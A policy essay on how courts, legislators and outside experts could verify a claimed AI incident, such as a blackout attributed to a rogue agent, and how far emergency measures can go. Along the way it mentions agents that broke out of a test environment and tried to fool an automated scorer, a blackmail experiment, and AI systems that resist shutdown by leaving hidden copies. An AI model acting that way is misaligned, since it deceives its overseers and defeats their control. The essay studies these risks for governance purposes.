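| US or UK government institute | Models that developers share | Answers to its government | High | Days to weeks | Its government decides |
| Congress | Anything it can subpoena | Partisan | Low without expert staff | Weeks to months | High |
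| Inspector general | The records of one government department | The president can remove them | Moderate | Months | High, except for secrets |
| Court | Evidence the parties produce or it orders | Strong | Low without experts | Hours for a temporary order, then months | Public rulings, some sealed evidence |
| Whistleblower | What they saw at work | May have a grievance | Often high | Any time | They risk their job or prosecution |
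| Journalist | What sources pass on | Usually good | Varies | Days | High |

No single checker is strong on every criterion, so a judge should combine checkers with different weaknesses. A victim can show that an attack happened but usually can't see the agent's instructions. An evaluator may see the instructions, but only those the developer provides. A claim is much stronger if the victim's and evaluator's accounts match in detail than if two evaluators agree after reading the same transcripts.

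Cloud companies could supply more evidence than they have so far. In July, agents used a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. A provider's records can show when someone created an account, who paid for it and which machines it contacted. These details could help expose a person posing as an agent. But Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so the provider may have almost as much at stake in the outcome as the developer.

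A victim may also become less independent over time. Within days of the July disclosure, Hugging Face had joined OpenAI's programme for trusted customers, and by October it was in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic. These arrangements don't make its earlier account less reliable, but the records it published before them are now especially useful.

Government institutes have excellent staff but limited powers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI released the model. The public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. Developers also have no duty to act on what the institutes find.

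Congress can obtain material that an evaluator agreed to keep private, because a confidentiality contract doesn't override a valid subpoena. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes a prediction that any congressional investigation would in practice subpoena METR. Members could then ask for the private version of the report on the Hugging Face break-in, which contains many excerpts that OpenAI would not let the investigators publish. But the majority party usually controls subpoenas, so Congress is a better check when the president's opponents run at least one chamber, as they will from January 2027.

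### What developers must report, and who sees it

New laws require some developers to tell a government about serious incidents. The public will mostly see summaries.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
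| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | An annual report by that office |
| The EU's AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models the Commission has enforced since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving models that pose a systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay" | Nothing automatically |

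A developer that has signed a voluntary European code of practice must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the July break-in, since nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than their developer. Platformer notes that nothing obliged the company to publish as much detail as it did.

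These reports are useful for checking dates. If a developer filed one before a politician took up the story, the politician did not invent the incident. A missing report is weaker evidence that the incident was invented, since the developer may have decided that the law didn't apply or may have broken it. When a report does exist, the developer wrote it, and the official who received it may have had no way to check it.

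California's act doesn't require outside audits, but developers must disclose how far they use outside evaluators. The European code generally expects a developer to bring in independent evaluators for its riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when it can't find qualified ones. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, says six technology companies pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord has no legal force. An official who cites an audit made under it should be able to say who chose the auditor, what the auditor could see and whether the company could edit the result.

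Whether an employee can safely contradict the official account depends on whistleblower laws. California's AI act protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks if they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover every engineer who might notice a forged transcript, though the state's general law protects workers who report lawbreaking. General laws in New York and Illinois protect employees who tell the authorities about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

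European law gives more protection to people who go public. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. A worker can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or straight away if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

### When the government makes the claim

All these duties require companies to report to governments. If an American energy secretary announces that a model has blacked out a city, no AI law requires the secretary to file a report, submit to an audit or show anyone the evidence.

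The government's own testers can't provide the missing independent check. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June letter that took Fable and Mythos offline. The center's scientists may be honest, but the department needs their support and can decide whether anyone sees their results.

In June Anthropic could at least answer the order in public and show the disputed report to a specialist of its choice. If the government had classified the order or the evidence, the company might have had to stay silent even with proof that the claim was false, and its employees could have faced prosecution for talking to a journalist.

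Secrecy also lets the claimant choose who checks the claim. Almost everyone who reads classified evidence needs a security clearance from the executive branch, and courts have rarely questioned a refusal to grant one since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Federal judges and members of Congress don't need clearances, so officials can't exclude them by denying one, though they can still refuse to hand over documents. But few judges or legislators could interpret an AI agent's transcript, so they would need experts who already had clearances. The court that oversees intelligence surveillance has been able to call on cleared outside advisers since 2015, and Congress could set up a similar panel for AI in advance.

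Judges would also have to insist on reading the evidence themselves. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft, and the Air Force said that its accident report contained secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this without looking at the report. The families obtained the report about half a century after the crash. It described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board. A later court refused to call the original claim a fraud, because the Air Force might reasonably have feared that the report would reveal how the aircraft worked. If the judges had read the report in private, they could have decided for themselves whether it needed to be kept secret.

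An inspector general, a government department's internal watchdog, can demand the department's records, including those showing who contacted whom before an announcement. But the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would issue shutdown orders under the Kill Switch bill, can stop an inquiry by that department's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Trump also removed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board that year, so giving AI investigators the board's powers would not by itself protect them from a president who was claiming an AI incident.

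Officials who know a claim is false have a limited way to report it. An employee of an intelligence agency can take a classified complaint to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting intelligence chief held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for about three weeks after that deadline. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the committees it existed.

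Foreign governments can help check an incident that crosses a border. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Within hours, officials on each side had suggested causes in the other country, including a nonexistent fire at an American nuclear plant. Three months later, investigators from both countries published interim findings. They blamed failures at an Ohio power company, including overgrown trees and faulty alarm software, and found no evidence of a deliberate attack. Neither government could easily have made the other accept its first explanation. A British institute could similarly help settle a dispute over an AI model, but it would need the logs as well as the model, and Britain might hesitate to embarrass an ally that shares intelligence with it.

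In the energy secretary's case, that leaves courts, members of Congress from both parties, state regulators, the utility and perhaps a foreign institute. To judge the claim, they would need:

- copies of the utility's and the developer's original logs, lodged with a court before officials take over any machines;
- cleared experts whom the claimant did not choose;
- permission to run the same model with the same instructions and safeguards;
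- the right to question the officials and contractors who had access to the control room;
- permission to publish a short answer to each of the five questions by a fixed date, even if the reasons have to stay secret.

Private hearings and redacted reasoning could protect intelligence sources and keep attackers from learning a technique. The government would have little reason to hide whether a model opened the breakers, since it has already told the public that one did.

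## How much control a claimed incident can justify, and for how long

Even if everything the energy minister says about the incident is true, it may not justify taking over the developer's data centres. It makes sense to check this early, because the check may take only an afternoon and needs no secret records. A judge can assume that a model opened the breakers without being told to and that the whole city went dark, then ask what allowed this to happen and whether the minister's measure would have prevented it.

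### Matching the measure to the cause

| What went wrong | What would address it | What it does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested an agent in a badly isolated environment | Stopping such tests until outsiders have checked the isolation; rules on testing | Withdrawing products that had no part in the test |
| The utility gave an agent more access than it needed | Removing the access; rules for utilities | Action against the developer |
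| A person told the agent to attack | Closing the account; prosecution | Emergency powers over autonomous AI |
| Users can get past a released model's safeguards | Restricting that model until the developer fixes it | Controls on models without the flaw |
| Agents keep running beyond their operator's reach | Shutting down the model wherever it runs; blocking the accounts and servers the agents use | Ownership of the developer |
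| Someone has copied the weights | Searching for the copies; warning cloud companies | Shutting down only the developer's own machines, which leaves the copies running |

None of these causes is enough to justify public ownership. A new owner would inherit the same engineers and leaky test environment, and would have to fix the same faults. People who want public ownership often have other reasons, such as sharing the profits from AI, and a blackout doesn't strengthen or weaken those reasons. A single incident can't show that rules don't work on a developer, but a long record could change the case for public ownership. Legislators might reasonably decide that rules don't work if the developer had ignored several orders and lied to inspectors.

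The wrong measure can leave the real fault unfixed. Klonick points out that most existing or proposed AI rules don't apply to models that a developer uses only internally, and the July break-in at Hugging Face began with such a model. She also warns that regulation is hard to replace even when everyone can see it works badly, and gives the example of the rules that led to cookie notices on websites.

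Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and adversarial cases. For accidents, such as many agents competing for electricity or money faster than people can intervene, he recommends automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset. For adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, he recommends a planned series of increasingly harsh steps. The most extreme is to shut down power supplies and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

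This gives a dishonest claimant a reason to describe an accident as an attack. Gruetzemacher calls verifying an incident crucial and very challenging, but leaves it outside his framework. He says catastrophes may often be easier to confirm than smaller incidents. That is probably true of whether an event such as a blackout happened, but less clearly true of what caused it, and the choice between his two responses depends on the cause.

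### Central control after a real disaster

Suppose an AI system has killed thousands of people and independent investigators agree it did. The case for putting all frontier development under one authority would then be serious. The authority could stop every large training run in the country in an afternoon, without negotiating with several companies. It could protect the weights with counter-intelligence officers, whom companies don't have. It could end the race in which a developer that pauses to fix a dangerous model loses customers to one that doesn't.

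The usual objection to central control is that it would give a few people control of an extremely powerful technology, and Forethought's work on coups describes what they might do with it. Central control would also remove most of the checks on the next claimed incident. If the government owned the only frontier developer, it would hold the models, the logs and the staff contracts, and no rival company could run the same task for comparison. This would make it much easier for a later official to fake an incident. The race between countries would also continue.

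A government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that people can use and modify open models with little oversight. If an open model caused a disaster, taking over the company that developed it would leave the downloaded copies working.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that the government might also damage what it seized. The author, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, imagines how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might continue. In this scenario, the government compels the company to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military work. The company obeys but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key researchers leave within a month, investors begin to price in political risk, and the company struggles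 to pay for the compute it has ordered. The government rescues it and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

This is only one plausible path. Staff who resent the government over a contract dispute might still work for it willingly after an incident that killed thousands of people. A government that took over to make AI safer might also accept slower progress, unless foreign developers kept going. But a government could get many of the benefits of central control without owning the companies. A regulator with the power to stop any large training run could act almost as fast as an owner and demand the same security from every developer. Several companies would also still have their own records, and any of them could contradict a false claim.

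### Could a faked incident justify anything?

Someone who expects AI to kill billions of people might think it right to fake a small incident to prevent a large one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne provide a premise for this argument, though they don't draw that conclusion. They imagine an AI system built in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

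The three philosophers conclude that people who see a ban as humanity's best hope should consider "accident leveraging", working to raise the chance that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. A deceiver could extend the argument by claiming that if the loss of a city might save humanity, a convincing fake might do the same without killing anyone.

The published debate seems to concern real accidents rather than invented ones, and even there critics object strongly. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They consider this strategy closer to terrorism than to letting machines replace workers. They prefer to rely on public anger over lost jobs, although they accept that this also has ethical problems.

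In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their proposal doesn't support causing accidents. They say it also doesn't support allowing them, which means standing by when you could have prevented an accident and would normally be expected to help. They want to put more effort into turning accidents that have already happened into good policy. That defence doesn't cover a faked accident, because no accident has happened.

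A deceiver might still try to justify the fake by its results, but the estimates would be little better than invented, and nobody else could check them without learning the secret. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, and a faked incident would frighten a government into measures that cut the chance to 9%. On average, the fake would save 10,000 lives. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that someone exposes the fake, which would discredit later warnings and raise the chance of disaster to 12%. The overall chance is then 10.5%, and the fake would add 5,000 deaths on average.

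A CIA operation in Pakistan provides some evidence of how much trust a well-meant deception can destroy. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the agency had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban cited the story in propaganda against vaccines. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later estimated that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with more support for Islamist groups, relative to districts with less. A faked AI incident would give similar material to anyone who wanted people to ignore the next real one.

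A deliberately caused accident would be hard to keep secret. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people who have done nothing to prevent an accident can't convincingly use it to argue for safety. Some people would therefore have to cause the accident while others, seemingly unconnected, used it to campaign for safety. They leave open whether anyone could coordinate this without the public finding out, and discovery would defeat the strategy.

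Lack of consent is a separate objection, and it applies even if nobody ever discovers the deception. Legislators who grant emergency powers after a staged attack have agreed to defend the country against that attack, not to act on the deceiver's theory about AI, which they might have rejected if they had heard it openly. The people who lose their jobs or savings because of the measure haven't agreed to it either. The fake itself may also do harm, because a frightened public can empty banks or block the roads to hospitals.

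Even a real disaster may not lead to useful action. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that people take a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers pandemics caused by AI, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no such event would bring an appropriate response. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the world might respond in confused ways, if at all.

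A faked incident would almost certainly cause confusion, because officials would base their measures on an invented cause. If contractors staged a blackout through a remote login, for example, the new rules would probably be about remote logins.

No official or campaigner is in a position to know that a disaster is certain, that a lie would prevent it and that nobody would ever learn the truth. If all three were true, many people would accept the lie, just as they would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Someone with real evidence of danger can also demonstrate it openly, by provoking a model in a test and publishing the set-up, as Anthropic did with its blackmail experiment.

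### Announced drills

A drill can use an invented story without deceiving anyone. The energy ministry might tell the utility that it will hold an exercise in March, then announce one morning that a fictional agent has opened fourteen breakers. Engineers would practise cutting off the agent, and outside observers would time them. The participants know the story is false. If the date is a surprise, they have at least agreed to surprise exercises. The ministry gains no powers from the exercise and can't cite it as an incident.

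Drills need clear labels. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency ran a missile drill using a recorded message that began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the phrase "this is not a drill". An employee thought the threat was real and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. An exercise about a rogue AI should therefore mark every message and file as fictional, because people could easily mistake a transcript forged for the drill for real evidence later.

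### Updating a belief about the blackout

Judges usually have to act while several explanations are still possible. Suppose that on the morning after the blackout, a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the minister's account is correct, a 35% chance that an AI agent did something real but the minister overstated it, and a 5% chance that people staged the event. Overstatement includes hiding that someone provoked the agent. For simplicity, the example leaves out misattribution.

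Investigators then find that the utility's logs match the developer's transcripts in detail. The judge asks how likely this match would be under each explanation. The probability might be 0.8 whether the minister is right or has exaggerated, because in both cases an agent really sent commands. It might be only 0.1 if people staged the event, because they would have had to plant matching details in two companies' records.

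| | As claimed | Real but overstated | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of matching logs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Estimate after the logs | 63% | 37% | 1% |
| Chance of an open route and disabled safeguards | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimate after both findings | 30% | 69% | 1% |

To get the third row, the judge multiplies each starting estimate by the number below it, which gives 0.48, 0.28 and 0.005. These add up to 0.765, and dividing each by that total gives about 63%, 37% and 1%. (The row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

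The logs nearly rule out staging, but they give no evidence about whether the agent acted autonomously. The minister's account was about 1.7 times as likely as exaggeration both before and after the match. An official who announced that the logs had "confirmed the rogue AI" would be claiming far more than they show.

Next, investigators find that somebody had left open a network route into the control room and switched off the agent's safeguards. A model that had really defeated the utility's protections would seldom have had such an easy way in, so the judge puts the probability of this finding at 0.2 under the minister's account and 0.8 under exaggeration. For staging, 0.5 seems fair, because people staging an attack might or might not leave such gaps. The chance that the minister is right falls to about 30%, and exaggeration becomes the most likely explanation at 69%.

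The result depends on the numbers chosen. A more suspicious judge might start at 45%, 25% and 30%. After the same two findings, they would reach about 29%, 65% and 6%, so the two judges would largely agree.

The value of 0.1 matters more. If the logs match only an account name, contractors with a stolen login could easily have produced the match, so its probability under staging should also be 0.8. The first judge would then end with a 6% chance of staging rather than 1%. A second agency's confirmation shouldn't change the estimates if that agency relied on the same files.

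### How sure officials need to be

A 30% chance that the claim is true may easily justify some measures but be far too low for others. As a rough rule, a measure is worth taking if the chance that the claim is true, multiplied by the harm the measure would prevent in that case, exceeds the measure's cost. Suppose that suspending the model for three days would cost its users $40 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the minister is right. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the minister is right is above 4%.

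Taking over the developer might cost $15 billion more than the suspension and, if the minister's account is true, prevent a further $20 billion of damage. The account would then need to be at least 75% likely to justify the takeover. If a takeover would prevent no more damage than the suspension, even certainty that the account is true would not justify it.

If a 4% chance is always enough for officials to get a suspension, anyone can get one with a weak story. This is tolerable only if the suspension gives little lasting benefit to whoever asks for it, so it should end soon and shouldn't give the ministry the developer's weights, customers' data or property. An official who has made a false claim before should also have to meet a higher standard.

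### Measures that lapse unless someone proves more

Governments can settle much of this before anything happens. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. China has gone further than most countries. Its national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. The policy institute Chatham House argues for preparation because governments forced to improvise everything would probably be too slow in an AI crisis.

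*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends deciding in advance which emergency powers officials may use and when, and what evidence they will publish or withhold. It would allow secrecy only for a specific, identified risk, with a later review. If the incident might have a foreign connection, officials would use an existing technical channel to the other country before blaming anyone in public. Writing the rules beforehand also helps against false claims, because nobody yet knows which minister or company the rules will favour.

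For the blackout, a workable set of rules might look like this. The periods are only illustrative.

| Period | What officials may do | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Disconnect the agent, suspend the model behind it and order everyone involved to preserve records | A sworn statement naming the systems and times, and at least one record from the victim |
| Days 4–14 | Keep the model out of systems where it could repeat the harm | A match between the victim's and developer's records, checked by someone the claimant did not choose |
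| Days 15–60 | Keep those limits and apply them to other models with the same fault | A public outside report on the cause, the set-up and any human involvement |
| After day 60 | Enforce permanent rules aimed at the fault | A vote in the legislature, with a date on which the rules expire unless it renews them |

Each measure lapses automatically unless officials prove what the next row requires. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep control. If an order lasts until someone cancels it, officials can keep control by delaying the review or losing the file. They also shouldn't be able to renew an order with the same evidence. Finding nothing new in two weeks of searching should count somewhat against the claim.

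Officials should copy the evidence before they switch anything off, if they can do so safely. Restarting a server destroys whatever was only in its memory, including messages agents hadn't yet saved. If the danger is too urgent for that, they should at least record what they switched off, when and on whose orders. The records should go to a court and an outside body as well as the ministry.

A suspension should also exempt users who would be in danger without the model. If a hospital uses it to monitor patients and the blackout had nothing to do with that service, cutting off the hospital could do more harm than the agent did.

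The outside review needs a deadline from the start. Reviewers may not be able to explain everything by day 14, but they can say whether the logs match and what they still haven't seen. If the developer refuses to hand over records, officials can reasonably keep a narrow suspension until it hands them over, but the order should lapse if the ministry is the one withholding records.

### An AI that would not wait

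The rules above let officials suspend the model on the first day with very little evidence, and they need more evidence only to keep control after that. The early suspension matters because a dangerous AI system might do its damage while officials were still collecting signatures. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

If even an hour is too long, the best answer is a cut-off that works without anyone's judgement. Gruetzemacher compares such cut-offs to the halts on stock exchanges. Except late in the day, American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, without anyone first having to work out why it fell. A utility could set its breakers to reject more than three opening commands a minute until an engineer resets them. This would stop a runaway agent,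 a criminal or the ministry's contractors equally well, and it would give no one new powers.

The need to act quickly is a poor argument for taking over an AI company, because replacing its managers and learning how its systems work could take weeks. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it, and changing the company's owner wouldn't recover those resources.

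Automatic expiry is harder to defend when an AI system is resisting shutdown. The system might leave dormant copies on other machines, and Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat would bring the danger back. Officials should therefore be able to extend a measure if they can point to signs of a remaining threat, such as stolen credentials still in use or unexplained traffic to a known server. The mere possibility of a hidden copy shouldn't be enough, because nobody can rule it out and the emergency would never end. Officials could let the developer resume its work and keep monitoring for copies long afterward.

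In the most extreme case, officials might say that they have to shut down a country's power or internet within the hour. No rule makes this decision safe, because people could die whether or not the shutdown goes ahead. Officials should at least need confirmation from two organisations with separate records. Gruetzemacher suggests preparing food, medicine and power supplies so that a shutdown would hurt fewer people. These preparations would also reduce the harm from a shutdown based on a false claim.

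### If the claim proves false

Officials should lift the measure the same day, without waiting to find out who was to blame. They should then trace everything else that relied on the claim, such as cancelled contracts, other agencies' orders or a bill before parliament. This is much easier if they have kept a list, from the first day, of every act that cites the incident. Users and the developer should get compensation, and the correction should be as prominent as the accusation. If officials took copies of the weights, an outside body should supervise their deletion, though nobody can be certain that every copy is gone.

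Investigators should separate mistakes from lies. An engineer who reported in good faith that an agent had opened the breakers shouldn't lose their job because a relay turned out to be at fault. Punishing honest mistakes would discourage people from reporting the next real incident. Someone who forged a transcript, or who hid a test result that contradicted the claim, should face prosecution.

A false claim can also involve a real fault. In the worked example, an agent had most likely done something real through a route that somebody left open. If so, the minister's case for taking the data centres fails, but the utility still needs to close the route.

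Officials may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a claim that later proves true. They should then suspend the model at once, tell anyone the agent may have reached, and publish the reasons for the original dismissal. They can do this only if they kept the records. An order to preserve evidence should therefore last much longer than an order to stop a model, because it imposes little burden and protects people against both errors.
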